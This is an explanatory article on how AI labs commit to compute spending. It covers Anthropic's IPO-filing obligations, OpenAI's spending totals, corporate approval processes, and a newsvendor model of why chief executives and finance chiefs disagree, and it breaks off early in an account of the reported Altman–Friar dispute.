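# Who decides how much an AI lab spends on computing: chief executives, finance chiefs and boards

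## What is a compute commitment, how much have the labs promised, and who normally approves it?

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models. Their main purchase is compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity they use to train models and run them for customers. Data centers take years to build, and developers want a paying tenant before they start. Labs therefore sign compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for computing capacity in future years.

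The sums are very large for such young companies. In a share-sale filing of November 10, 2026, Anthropic reported about $900 billion of purchase and lease obligations, most of them for compute and some running to 2045. Its revenue in the latest quarter had been $17 billion. A lab loses customers to rivals with spare capacity if it orders too little compute, and may run out of money if it orders too much. The chief executive usually decides how much to order, with advice from the finance chief and the consent of the board of directors. News outlets have reported a dispute over how much compute to buy at OpenAI between Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Sarah Friar, the finance chief.

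### How a lab buys compute

The simplest way to get compute is to rent it by the hour from a cloud provider, a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft that owns data centers and lets others use them. A frontier lab needs too much compute for that, so it reserves capacity years ahead. Many of these reservations are take-or-pay, meaning the buyer pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it. Suppose a lab promises to spend at least $10 billion in a year but uses only $6 billion of capacity. It still owes the other $4 billion, so each unit it used costs two-thirds more than planned.

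Much of what outsiders know about these contracts comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, and from amendments filed over the next three weeks. Zinner (2026) sets out the terms in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Anthropic agreed to spend a minimum amount with each of its three big cloud suppliers: $44.9 billion with Microsoft by May 2033, about $114.5 billion with Google by July 2033, and $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036. If its spending with Google or Amazon falls short, it pays the difference, subject to some adjustments. It can end any of the three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach, though it may drop the parts of the Microsoft deal that cover capacity Microsoft never delivered. The agreements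 set no price for leaving early, so Anthropic would still owe the rest of the minimum if it stopped using the capacity.

A week later, Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google was $121.3 billion, bringing the total for the three cloud suppliers to $276.2 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Sean adds that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, so a late data center also delays payment.

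Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's rocket company, are much easier to leave. The agreements date from May 2026 and set a fee of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to SpaceX's share filing, quoted in Willison (2026). According to Zinner, after further deals Anthropic had agreed by October to spend up to $120.5 billion, and it expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivered all the capacity in December. The non-cancelable periods end in January and March 2027, and after that either company can cancel on 90 days' written notice. Leaving would then cost roughly $9.3 billion, which is three months of fees at the full rate and about a thirteenth of the $120.5 billion total. Because SpaceXAI can also cancel, a lab that depends on the capacity could lose it 90 days after receiving notice.

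Short contracts also cost more per unit. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic told investors that it took delivery of $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, and that this compute "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic did not name the supplier. SpaceX's largest customer paid it $5,028 million in the same quarter, and Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic. *Anthropic, Amended* sets the two figures side by side but goes no further than Bloomberg's report in linking the companies.

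A lab can also lease chips that investors have paid for. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a deal of roughly $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were reportedly arranging. A special-purpose vehicle, a company set up only to hold certain assets, would borrow the money, buy Google's custom AI chips (TPUs) and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, a chipmaker, would partly protect the senior lenders if the chips were worth less than expected at the end of the lease. The parties reportedly meant to keep the debt off Anthropic's balance sheet. Anthropic would still owe the rent, and a tenant that returns equipment early ordinarily has to pay most of the remaining rent.

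Anthropic also relies on leasing in Anthropic Direct, its plan for data centers of its own. Forlini (2026) explains in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that partners find the land, power and buildings and run the sites, while Anthropic rents the computing equipment. She puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five-year leases, before interest. Anthropic secures data center space years ahead, which fixes that part of the bill, but puts off committing to chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain," as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors.

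Suppliers also lend to their customers, or buy their shares, which helps the customers pay. Forlini lists $42 billion of potential financing from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Broadcom's line exists specifically to cover Anthropic's rent. The conditions deserve more attention than the amounts. Google can defer money tied to revenue targets, Zinner reports, and Amazon releases its money in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity. Some of Google's support could therefore go missing in a year when revenue disappoints, which is when Anthropic would need it, while Amazon's support grows as Anthropic takes on more capacity. (Anthropic had beaten Google's revenue targets up to the filing, and had drawn none of that $20 billion by the end of June.)

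Conditions in a contract can also release the lab from a commitment. Lambda and Nscale are "neoclouds," young companies that borrow to build data centers for AI. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the analyst Nick Patience wrote that Anthropic could terminate a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda because Lambda had missed a lease deadline, and that up to $44.6 billion with Nscale depended on financing that nobody had yet found. Anthropic might pay little in fees to leave these contracts, but it would have to find the computing capacity elsewhere.

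### What Anthropic has promised in total

Zinner points out that Anthropic left the totals in its table of commitments blank in the first version of the S-1. Reporters added up the figures themselves on October 26, using different rows. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, reported $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases. Forlini added $125 billion to $150 billion to that figure for further capacity that suppliers will deliver between 2028 and 2031. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, started with the cloud contracts and got $475 billion, or as much as $750 billion with chip leases. Two days later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the commitments at roughly $800 billion.

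Anthropic then supplied totals itself, reporting $895.4 billion in the amendment of November 2. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) describes what that figure includes. Anthropic raised the total to $900.9 billion in the amendment of November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

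| Total | Given by | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Hoffman and colleagues | Future compute and infrastructure leases | Capacity for delivery in 2028–2031; probably the cloud minimums |
| $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud purchases: $389.9 billion with Amazon, Google, SpaceXAI and Microsoft, plus Nscale and Lambda | Chip leases |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | The $417 billion, plus $125–150 billion for delivery in 2028–2031 | Probably the cloud minimums |
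| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | The $475 billion, plus deals to lease chips | Probably some of the leases in the $417 billion |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | Compute commitments as a whole, rounded | Not itemized beside the figure |
| $895.4 billion | EconoTimes | Purchases and leases of every kind, with leases that have not begun and deals made after September 30 | $150–175 billion of estimated payments with no fixed dollar amount |
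| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | The same obligations, updated to November 10 | No separate estimate given |

Some of the entries marked "probably" are based on arithmetic. The four minimums and maximums that Zinner lists for Microsoft, Google, Amazon and SpaceXAI add up to exactly $389.9 billion, which is clearly where Kahn started. Adding the $125.2 billion of Anthropic Direct rent and the top estimate of $150 billion for later chip capacity to $475 billion gives almost exactly $750 billion. Adding $417 billion to $475 billion gives $892 billion, very close to the total that Anthropic published a week later. If that is more than coincidence, the two lower figures were parts of the same total, one covering leases and the other cloud purchases, and anyone who quoted only one of them left out the rest.

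Forlini writes that Anthropic signed a $417 billion deal with various providers on December 31, 2025, but that date is not credible. Her own article dates the SpaceX deals from May to October 2026 and the start of the Anthropic Direct leases to around September 30, 2026. SpaceX also gives May 2026 for its first agreements. December 31 is the last day of Anthropic's accounting year, and companies state their obligations as of, or since, such a date. It is much more likely that an accounting date was misreported as a signing date than that several suppliers signed for $417 billion on a single day.

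About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, nearly a quarter, is in arrangements that Anthropic or its supplier can already terminate, or that depend on something that has not happened yet, such as the supplier's financing or a permit. Cape Fear Advisors notes that only about $4.3 billion of that portion falls due by September 2027. That is less than two months of SpaceXAI fees at the full rate, so the $213.8 billion apparently excludes the SpaceXAI agreements, whose exit rights had not yet taken effect. Subtracting the $213.8 billion from the total is therefore not a reliable way to work out how much Anthropic must pay under all circumstances.

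The payments are spread over many years. According to the November 10 figures, Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion that it owes in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. The years from late 2027 to 2030 would average about $117 billion each. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 17, the day before it priced the shares, but $900.9 billion is the latest total that the press has reported from the filings.

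Anthropic has a lot of cash to pay these bills. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand before the share sale, out of $141 billion raised over the company's history. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that the offering had closed at 1.127 billion shares for $83 each. Outside shareholders sold about 23.6 million of those, according to the Anthropic (2026) pricing announcement, so the company's share was about $91.6 billion before the banks' fees. A private sale of shares, planned at $26 billion, closed at the same time. Without counting the private sale, the cash would cover about three years of bills at the coming year's rate, or somewhat less than two at the average rate for the years after that.

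### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

The rest has to come from revenue, which has been strong in 2026. Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of the year. In the second quarter, it spent $5.6 billion on compute, or 48 cents per dollar of its $11.6 billion in revenue. Zinner reports that the company's spending on compute and infrastructure fell from about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic says the share fell because revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity it had already committed to.

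But fixed costs also magnify the effect of a fall in revenue. If second-quarter revenue had been 20 percent lower, at $9.3 billion, and the compute bill had stayed the same, the amount left after compute would have fallen almost 40 percent, from $6.0 billion to $3.7 billion.

In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew to $17.0 billion, but its compute spending grew faster, to $9.9 billion, or 58 cents per dollar of revenue. An operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes this to expensive short-term capacity. Anthropic also cites $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, collects reports of an $80.7 billion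 net loss for the first half, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting adjustment caused by the company's rising valuation. The operating loss for those six months was $693 million.

(One pair of figures in circulation does not fit with the others. Kahn gives $2.4 billion for serving customers in the first half and $9.7 billion for computing in research, $12.1 billion together. Zinner's 55 percent implies about $9 billion. The larger sum would mean that compute cost more in the first quarter than in the second, when the business was more than twice as big, so the $9.7 billion may well include research spending other than compute.)

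Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has. About $13.1 billion of its first-half revenue, some 80 percent, came from businesses that pay for what they use, and Kahn reports that much of its revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut back or leave with limited or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue still to come, less than a tenth of the minimum it owes Amazon alone. The company has been trying to narrow the gap by offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum spend.

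Four quarters of revenue like the third would bring Anthropic about $67.8 billion, less than the $70.7 billion in commitments due over the twelve months from the end of September. Those commitments don't include salaries. Given its cash, the company does not need a surge in revenue to meet them, but it does need to keep growing to meet later ones. It told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," and also told them to expect its growth rate to decline.

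### OpenAI's three totals

The figures for OpenAI are looser, and people often compare them as if they measured the same thing. In November 2025 Altman wrote that the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years. He called them commitments, but the deals announced that autumn ranged from signed cloud contracts to a letter of intent with the chipmaker Nvidia, which states plans that the parties have yet to turn into a contract. The $1.4 trillion is best read as the chief executive's own sum of deals at different stages.

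In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it was targeting about $600 billion in compute spending by 2030. In a presentation prepared in July for a computing deal, it forecast spending about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to the end of 2030, the *Financial Times* reported in September. The forecast is about 43 percent above the February target. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautions that part of the gap may come from a difference in definition, since the February figure covered only compute and the July figure includes infrastructure.

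The totals also cover different periods. Spread evenly, $1.4 trillion over eight years is $175 billion a year, and $856 billion over five years is $171 billion a year. If the $600 billion also covers the five years from 2026, it is $120 billion a year. By this rough measure, OpenAI cut its plans in February and had reversed most of the cut by July, although the headline totals suggest a steep fall and only a partial recovery. Actual spending will not be even, and a growing lab would spend more in the later years.

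The same July presentation projected that OpenAI would burn $278 billion in cash from 2026 to 2030, down from about $305 billion in a forecast made in May. Cash burn is the amount by which a company's cash spending exceeds its cash income. According to Stan, spending can rise while burn falls because partners finance much of the construction. The July forecast also assumes that revenue climbs from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. Someone deciding whether to sign the next contract most needs to know how much OpenAI would owe if that revenue did not arrive, which none of the three totals shows.

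### How a company ordinarily approves a commitment

Large companies have a fairly standard procedure for contracts of this size, though details vary. What follows is the common pattern, not an account of any one lab.

A compute commitment begins with a forecast. Researchers estimate how much compute they will need for training, the sales staff estimate how much customers will use, and the finance department turns both into revenue and cost. The finance chief runs this department and is also responsible for funding, accounting and the controls meant to catch errors and unauthorized spending. A forecast for a young market is a wide range, and it is easiest to object when somebody chooses which point in the range to plan on. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, according to EconoTimes, meaning that actual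 growth should beat it about nine times in ten. Objections at this stage are also easy to avoid, because the chief executive's own staff can prepare a separate forecast, or people can reduce the range to a single number as they pass it up the company.

Next, the infrastructure team writes a business case that sets out the supplier, capacity, price, contract length and exit terms. A good one also prices alternatives, such as a shorter contract at a higher rate. If the only alternative it lists is having no compute at all, the decision has effectively been made before the finance department sees it.

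Finance then checks whether the company could still pay if revenue came in at the low end, where the money would come from, and how the contract would appear in the accounts. Lawyers check the termination clauses. The finance chief has the most influence at this stage. Useful objections usually seek changes to the deal, such as a smaller minimum, a later start, an exit after two years, or a condition that funding be in place first. A chief executive can get around the review by negotiating directly with the head of the supplier and announcing the deal before finance has finished. Even a non-binding letter of intent is then hard to withdraw, because customers, investors and the supplier's lenders have heard about it.

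The chief executive decides. In most companies the finance chief reports to the chief executive, who can overrule the finance chief's advice and usually has a strong say in whether the finance chief keeps the job. A finance chief who is overruled can object in writing, ask for the objection to go to the directors, or eventually resign.

Above a certain amount, the chief executive needs the consent of the board, the directors who oversee the company for its owners and who hire and dismiss the chief executive. (Who chooses the directors differs from lab to lab; at Anthropic, a trust with no financial stake elects a majority.) A written policy, often called a delegation of authority, sets how much each officer may commit without asking, and a contract for billions of dollars would exceed almost any such limit. However, the directors vote on papers written by management, so they may never hear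 an objection that was dropped at an earlier stage. Management can also split a purchase into several contracts below the limit, or enlarge an old contract by amendment. The SpaceXAI agreements show how fast a series of deals can grow, from $1.25 billion a month in May to an expected $3.1 billion by December. Nothing in the public record suggests that management bypassed Anthropic's board in that case. But a limit on each separate contract would do little to control that kind of growth, so a careful board sets a limit on the running total.

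The audit committee is a group of directors that oversees financial reporting, controls and the outside auditor. It does not normally approve purchases, but it gives the finance chief another route to the board. The committee can meet the finance chief and the auditor without the chief executive, and a finance chief who thinks the forecast is unsound, or that the company is describing its obligations misleadingly, can say so there. This works only if the committee asks about such concerns and the finance chief raises them.

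Finally, an officer with authority to bind the company signs the contract. After that, anyone who objects can change only what the exit clauses allow, which is very little for the Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums. If a contract has an exit date, management can reconsider the commitment then. Anthropic's first exit date for SpaceXAI is in January 2027, when it will have to weigh about $3.1 billion a month in fees against the risk that replacement capacity arrives late.

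## Why can a chief executive and a finance chief read the same forecast and want different amounts?

A demand forecast gives a range of outcomes and the probability of each. To decide how much compute to order, the buyer must also judge how bad a shortage would be compared with an excess. Two executives can accept every number in the forecast but want very different contracts because they disagree about that judgment.

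Operations researchers call a simple version of this choice the newsvendor problem. A newsvendor buys papers in the morning without knowing how many people will want one, and cannot sell the leftovers the next day. *The Newsvendor Problem* (Porteus, 2008) says the problem occurs whenever someone must fix the amount of a resource before learning how much they need, and knows the economic consequences of having too much or too little. Labs must also commit before they know their needs, because data centers take a year or two to build, but much of what their executives argue about is what those consequences would be.

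### The rule for how much to order

Q is the amount ordered, and F(Q) is the probability that demand is Q or less. Cu is the cost of being one unit short, usually the profit lost on that unit. Co is the cost of having one unit too many, usually its price minus what the company can recover.

Suppose a lab plans to order Q units and considers adding one more. The extra unit helps only if demand exceeds Q, which has probability 1 − F(Q), and it then saves the lab Cu. Otherwise it sits idle and costs Co. Adding the unit makes sense as long as

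Cu × (1 − F(Q)) > Co × F(Q).

As Q rises, the left side falls and the right side grows. The best order is where the two are equal, which gives

F(Q) = Cu / (Cu + Co).

The lab should keep ordering computing until its chance of having enough equals the shortage cost divided by the sum of the shortage and excess costs. If the two costs are equal, it should order the median forecast.

A forecast might put median demand at 100 units, with a lognormal distribution and a log standard deviation of 0.5. Demand would then land between about 61 and 165 units roughly two times in three. A chief executive who thinks each unit of shortage costs three times as much as each unit of excess would order at the 75th percentile, about 140 units. A finance chief who reverses the weights would order at the 25th percentile, about 71 units, or roughly half as much. Better market research would bring the two orders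 closer only by narrowing the range of likely demand. If it halved the log standard deviation, they would order about 118 and 84 units.

The weights can come from the company's own accounts. If compute is useful only for serving customers, Cu is revenue minus cost, Co is cost, and the formula reduces to the profit margin. But a lab has several margins to choose from. OpenAI's gross margin was 33 percent in 2025, according to *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Are Missing Their Own Margin Forecasts* (Muppidi, 2026), while its "compute margin," which covers only paying users, reached roughly 70 percent that October. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had not released the compute margin figures. In the example above, a 33 percent margin implies an order of 80 units, and 70 percent implies 130.

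Both margins are averages, so neither is quite the right input for the rule, which uses Cu, the profit on the next unit of compute. If a lab that runs short would slow down its free users first, the next unit earns very little right away, although some of those users might subscribe later if they aren't slowed down. An executive who cares about that later revenue will set Cu much higher than one working on this year's budget.

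### Bad years and the risk of failure

The basic rule averages over all outcomes, but a finance chief may care mainly about the bad ones. *Newsvendor Conditional Value-at-Risk Minimisation* (2022) covers buyers who judge an order by its average result in the worst cases. Suppose the finance chief agrees that a shortage costs three times as much as an excess, but looks only at profit in the worst third of outcomes, which are the years of weak demand. The rule now applies within that third. Three quarters of one third is one quarter, so the finance chief orders at the 25th percentile, which is 71 units again. That is 69 units fewer than the chief executive orders, even though they agree about the forecast and the costs.

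A cash limit has a similar effect. Say the company can pay for L idle units before its money runs out, and that failing costs a further amount K. It fails if demand is below Q − L, so the best order now satisfies

Cu × (1 − F(Q)) = Co × F(Q) + K × f(Q − L),

where f is the probability density, meaning how likely demand is to land close to that level. The added term makes each extra unit more expensive, which lowers the best order. Keep the chief executive's weights (Cu = 3, Co = 1), let the company survive 80 idle units, and let failure cost as much as 200 idle units. An order of 140 then carries about a 15 percent chance of failure. The best order drops to about 116, where the chance is about 2 percent. The company gives up a sixth of the order and removes most of the danger.

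The limit has no effect on the finance chief's order of 71, since the company can afford to leave all 71 units idle. If the chief executive raises enough money to pay for 140 idle units, a finance chief who was worried only about cash should accept the larger order, but one who thinks idle capacity is worse than lost sales will still object.

In *Managing inventory and production capacity in start-up firms*, Archibald, Possani and Thomas (2015) model a start-up that sets its capacity and orders parts in each period before it knows demand, and fails if its capital falls below zero. A start-up that maximizes its chance of survival often keeps capacity well below the profit-maximizing level for a considerable time. The work grew out of a real manufacturer whose managers thought expansion was too risky, even though the firm often struggled to meet demand.

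This result applies only in part to AI labs. The model assumes that demand has the same distribution in every period and that turning a customer away does not affect later demand. In Benedito and Corominas's version of the newsvendor problem, shortages reduce future demand, so they can endanger a seller, as can bankruptcy. Competition can also reverse the advice. *Capacity Investment Timing by Start-ups and Established Firms in New Markets* finds that a start-up trying to survive against an established firm will invest first when demand is very uncertain, provided that costs don't fall too steeply over time. OpenAI's position against Google seems similar, but it is doubtful that the condition on costs holds, because Muppidi notes that the average cost of renting computing power fell throughout 2025.

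### Amodei's argument about being wrong by a year

Dario Amodei has given the most detailed public account of the cash limit. According to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, he described a "cone of uncertainty" at the DealBook Summit on December 3, 2025. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years, to between $8 billion and $10 billion. He did not know whether it would reach $20 billion or $50 billion the next year, but he already had to decide how much compute to have in 2027. He said the buffer in the cone "is basically determined by my margins," which is close to what the newsvendor rule implies.

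Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worked through the numbers in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Anthropic began the year with about $10 billion in annualized revenue. If revenue grew tenfold in each of the next two years, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. A buyer who trusted that trend could order $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, starting then, for a total commitment of $5 trillion. If revenue reached only $800 billion, Amodei said, "no hedge on earth" could prevent bankruptcy. The buyer would also go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or if the growth came a year late.

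The $800 billion case is weak evidence, because no sensible buyer would commit all of its forecast revenue to compute. A year's delay is a much more serious concern. At tenfold annual growth, a company that is one year behind schedule has a tenth of the revenue it planned for, or $100 billion instead of $1 trillion. Even if it had committed only a third of its forecast revenue, it would owe more than three times what it took in. A company that doubles every year would still have half its planned revenue after the same delay. People usually cite fast growth as the reason to order more compute, but it also makes a timing error far more expensive.

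Patel objected that this caution seemed at odds with Amodei's other views. Amodei expects AI systems with the abilities of "a country of geniuses" within one to three years, and such systems should be worth trillions of dollars. Amodei answered that he is fairly confident about the technology but much less sure how quickly customers will pay for it. The delay could be one or two years, or conceivably five, and being off by a couple of years can be "ruinous" for someone who has already bought the data centers.

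Amodei aims to be safe in the 10th-percentile scenario, but cash and margins can allow a fairly large order even under that cautious rule. In the worked example, 10th-percentile demand is about 53 units, and a company that can carry 80 idle units could order about 133 and still pay its bills. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic had bought enough compute to benefit from "pretty strong upside worlds," though not from another full year of tenfold growth.

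This approach left Anthropic paying high prices for short-term compute in 2026, when its third-quarter revenue was running at about $68 billion a year, above the top of the range Amodei had given in December. He had said openly that he accepted this risk. At DealBook he said that some players were "YOLOing," or betting recklessly, and he told Patel of his impression that some had not "written down the spreadsheet." These remarks about competitors deserve more caution, because he named no company and gave no evidence, and it helps Anthropic if investors think its rivals are careless.

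### Altman's argument for buying more

Sam Altman has long been relaxed about spending. In May 2024 he told students at Stanford that somebody "more business-minded" at OpenAI was probably worried about how much it spent, "but I kinda don't," Fortune (2024) reported. By September 2025 he acknowledged that some people would "get burned on overinvesting" and others on too little capacity, according to Newsio (2025).

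In a post on X on November 6, 2025, quoted by CIOL, Sam Altman wrote that the danger to OpenAI of having too little computing power was "more significant and more likely than the risk of having too much." He argued that large projects take years to build, that demand already exceeded supply, and that OpenAI was having to limit how much customers could use. He also accepted that companies should be allowed to fail without a government rescue.

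Altman makes two claims about shortages. He calls them "more significant" than excesses, which means that Cu is larger than Co, and "more likely", which is a claim about the forecast. A company that follows the newsvendor rule and thinks shortages are worse will order until a shortage is *less* likely than an excess. If shortages were both worse and more likely, OpenAI had ordered too little and should have bought more until shortages were no longer more likely. A finance chief can test the claim about likelihood against the forecast each time a new contract comes up. The claim about costs is much harder to test, because it depends on what happens to a lab that falls behind.

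OpenAI has tried to show investors that falling behind on computing hurts a lab. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* quotes an OpenAI memo that puts the company's capacity at 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and estimates Anthropic's at 1.4 gigawatts, rising to 7 or 8 by the end of 2027. (Data center capacity is usually given as electrical power.) "Compute is now a product constraint," OpenAI wrote. Kim agrees, and says that heavy demand often makes Claude unusable. But Anthropic's revenue still grew very quickly in 2026, so a lab could evidently survive running short, at least if its customers wanted its product badly enough to wait.

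### What a shortage cost OpenAI in 2025

The best evidence on the cost of ordering too little comes from OpenAI and became public through leaks. OpenAI expected a gross margin of 46 percent in 2025 and got 33 percent, down from 40 percent the year before. Muppidi reports that OpenAI told potential investors that demand had exceeded its expectations and that it had to buy more expensive access to servers. Zitron's *OpenAI CFO Doesn't Believe Company Ready For IPO* quotes a later report in The Information that gives the same explanation and attributes it to a person with knowledge of the presentation.

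Inference, the computing needed to answer users' requests, cost OpenAI $8.4 billion in 2025, 27 percent more than the $6.6 billion forecast that summer. The extra $1.8 billion is about 14 percent of the year's revenue, enough to explain the whole 13-point miss. Revenue was $13.1 billion, only $100 million, or less than 1 percent, above OpenAI's forecast, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. The two forecasts may not be from the same time, so the comparison between them is uncertain.

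The unexpected demand brought in very little extra money that year. Much of that demand probably came from nonpaying users, or from subscribers who used more compute for the same fee. Nonpaying users accounted for $3.9 billion of the inference bill. OpenAI had also launched reasoning models and the video generator Sora, which need more computing power than ordinary text queries. It had let users try compute-heavy features such as image generation before it set limits. The reports do not separate the cost of higher prices from the cost of more use.

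A chief executive could take this as a reason to reserve more capacity next time. A finance chief could reasonably reply that OpenAI should have limited free use sooner. Anthropic's expected gross margin for 2025, 40 percent, was also 10 points below an earlier goal, and its inference costs were higher than projected. Muppidi says the reason is unclear, so these figures don't show which view is right.

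Even if a lab always needs extra compute, and extra compute always hurts margins, Zitron's conclusion that the lab will either never make a profit or fail from buying too much doesn't follow. When a lab can buy capacity at short notice, a shortage costs it only the price difference. If late capacity costs 50 percent more than reserved capacity, Cu is half of Co, and the rule sets the order at the 33rd percentile, or 81 units in the example. The lab would then buy at the last minute in two years out of three, and would be right to. This plan works only if there is capacity to buy. If every lab runs short at the same time, each loses the whole sale and perhaps the customer, which makes the case for a large reservation much stronger.

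### Where the model fits badly

The newsvendor model treats compute as something a company buys to meet customer demand, but labs use much of theirs for research. OpenAI's accounts for 2025 show $19.18 billion in research and development spending and a $7.5 billion cost of revenue, according to TechSpot. Microsoft received $10.59 billion of the research spending. (The cost of revenue is lower than the $8.4 billion for inference, so the accounts evidently sort the costs differently.) Customer demand determines how much of this research a lab can pay for but not how much is worth doing, and the lab's researchers will have their own views on that.

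A lab can also use spare capacity for research. Amodei described to Patel an imaginary lab that buys $100 billion of compute a year. Half of it serves customers and supports $150 billion of revenue, while the other half trains new models, leaving a $50 billion profit. If demand is higher than expected, the lab shifts compute from research to customers and profit rises. If revenue is only half what the lab expected, serving customers takes $25 billion of compute, research gets $75 billion, and the lab loses $25 billion. The chief executive may be content with the extra $25 billion of research compute, but the finance chief has to find $25 billion in cash. Amodei thinks returns to research diminish, so the extra compute is worth less than the first $50 billion.

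Being able to resell also lowers the cost of buying too much. In a teaching example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a shop pays $55 for an ornament, sells it for $80, and can always sell leftovers for $40. An unsold ornament costs the shop $15 and a missed sale costs it $25, so it should order enough to have a 62.5 percent chance of meeting demand. If leftovers were worthless, the figure would fall to about 31 percent. A lab can sometimes sublet spare computing capacity if its contract allows. But it is most likely to have spare capacity when demand for AI is weak everywhere, and other labs may then be trying to sublet theirs. A finance chief would be wise to assume the resale price of a bad year, which could be far below today's.

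A lab that has committed to too much computing may also be able to renegotiate. Its supplier may accept a smaller or later payment rather than see the lab go bankrupt, especially if the lab is one of its largest customers. The excess then costs the lab less than the contract implies, but the lab can't know how much less when it signs, and the supplier may want shares or stricter terms in return.

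Finally, the model allows only one order. *Implementation of the Newsvendor Model with Clearance Pricing* describes the standard setting as a short selling season with no chance to restock. Labs can instead buy in stages, as Anthropic does by leaving its chip orders until later, and learn more about demand before each purchase. Staging may be the easiest compromise between the two executives, because it limits the loss in a bad year while still allowing a large order in a good one. However, a lab that waits pays higher prices or loses its place in the queue.

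### Pay, liability and reputation

The explanations so far assume that both executives want what is best for the company. Their personal circumstances may also lead them to want different amounts. There is little direct evidence of this at the AI labs, so what follows is general reasoning.

Pay is the most obvious cause. An executive with a large shareholding gains a great deal if the company wins its market, but loses at most the value of the shares if it fails, however much the company owes its suppliers. This gives the executive a reason to prefer a larger computing order. Finance chiefs usually hold shares too, so their incentives differ only in degree. A founder who is already rich may care more about winning than about the money, while a finance chief with a smaller stake may prefer a safe gain to a small chance of a larger one.

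Personal liability matters more once a company sells shares to the public. In the United States, both executives then certify the financial reports, but the finance chief oversees the work behind the numbers and is likely to be questioned first if the company described its obligations misleadingly or ran out of cash without warning. A large commitment based on an uncertain forecast increases that legal risk, while a missed sales opportunity rarely leads to a lawsuit.

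Reputation may well be the strongest of these pressures. Idle capacity appears in the accounts as a cost that can be traced to a specific contract and date, and people ask why the finance chief let it happen. Lost sales don't appear in the accounts, but people notice the outages, delayed products and customers moving to a rival, and tend to blame the chief executive. OpenAI's experience in 2025 was a partial exception, because it paid a high price to cover its shortage. That reduced its gross margin, which finance chiefs have to explain to investors.

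The two executives can want different amounts even if both are honest and the chief executive isn't overconfident, a problem researchers have studied separately. But both have a reason to argue about the forecast when they really disagree about how bad a shortage would be compared with an excess. It is easier to say in a meeting that demand will be higher than to admit to preferring the risk of bankruptcy to losing to Google. If both accept the same forecast and one wants 140 units, the formula shows that this executive is treating a shortage as three times as bad as an excess, and colleagues can ask why.

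## What happened between Sam Altman and Sarah Friar at OpenAI?

In April 2026 two news outlets reported that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, doubted the company could afford the compute it was committing to, and that she and Sam Altman disagreed. The two executives jointly dismissed the second report. Nearly all the evidence for the dispute comes from anonymous sources. Much more is on the record about the surrounding events, including who Friar reported to, what she said in public and how OpenAI's plans changed afterwards.

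### A new boss for the finance chief

Friar joined OpenAI in 2024 from Nextdoor, a neighborhood social network where she had been chief executive. In August 2025 OpenAI had her report to Fidji Simo instead of Altman. Altman had hired Simo, the former head of the grocery-delivery company Instacart, to run OpenAI's products and business. Nusca (2026), in *Things are getting weird on OpenAI’s leadership team*, and Hinchliffe (2026), in *Fidji Simo steps back from OpenAI*, both state the reporting line as fact.

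Finance was one of several functions OpenAI placed under Simo. An August 2025 article from The Verge, which techyes reproduced, said she was also expected to take charge of the chief operating officer, the product chief and the leaders of marketing, policy, legal and human resources. Altman would keep the research leaders and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who oversaw the data center program called Stargate. Hinchliffe described Simo as running nearly every aspect of the business while Altman handled research and compute.

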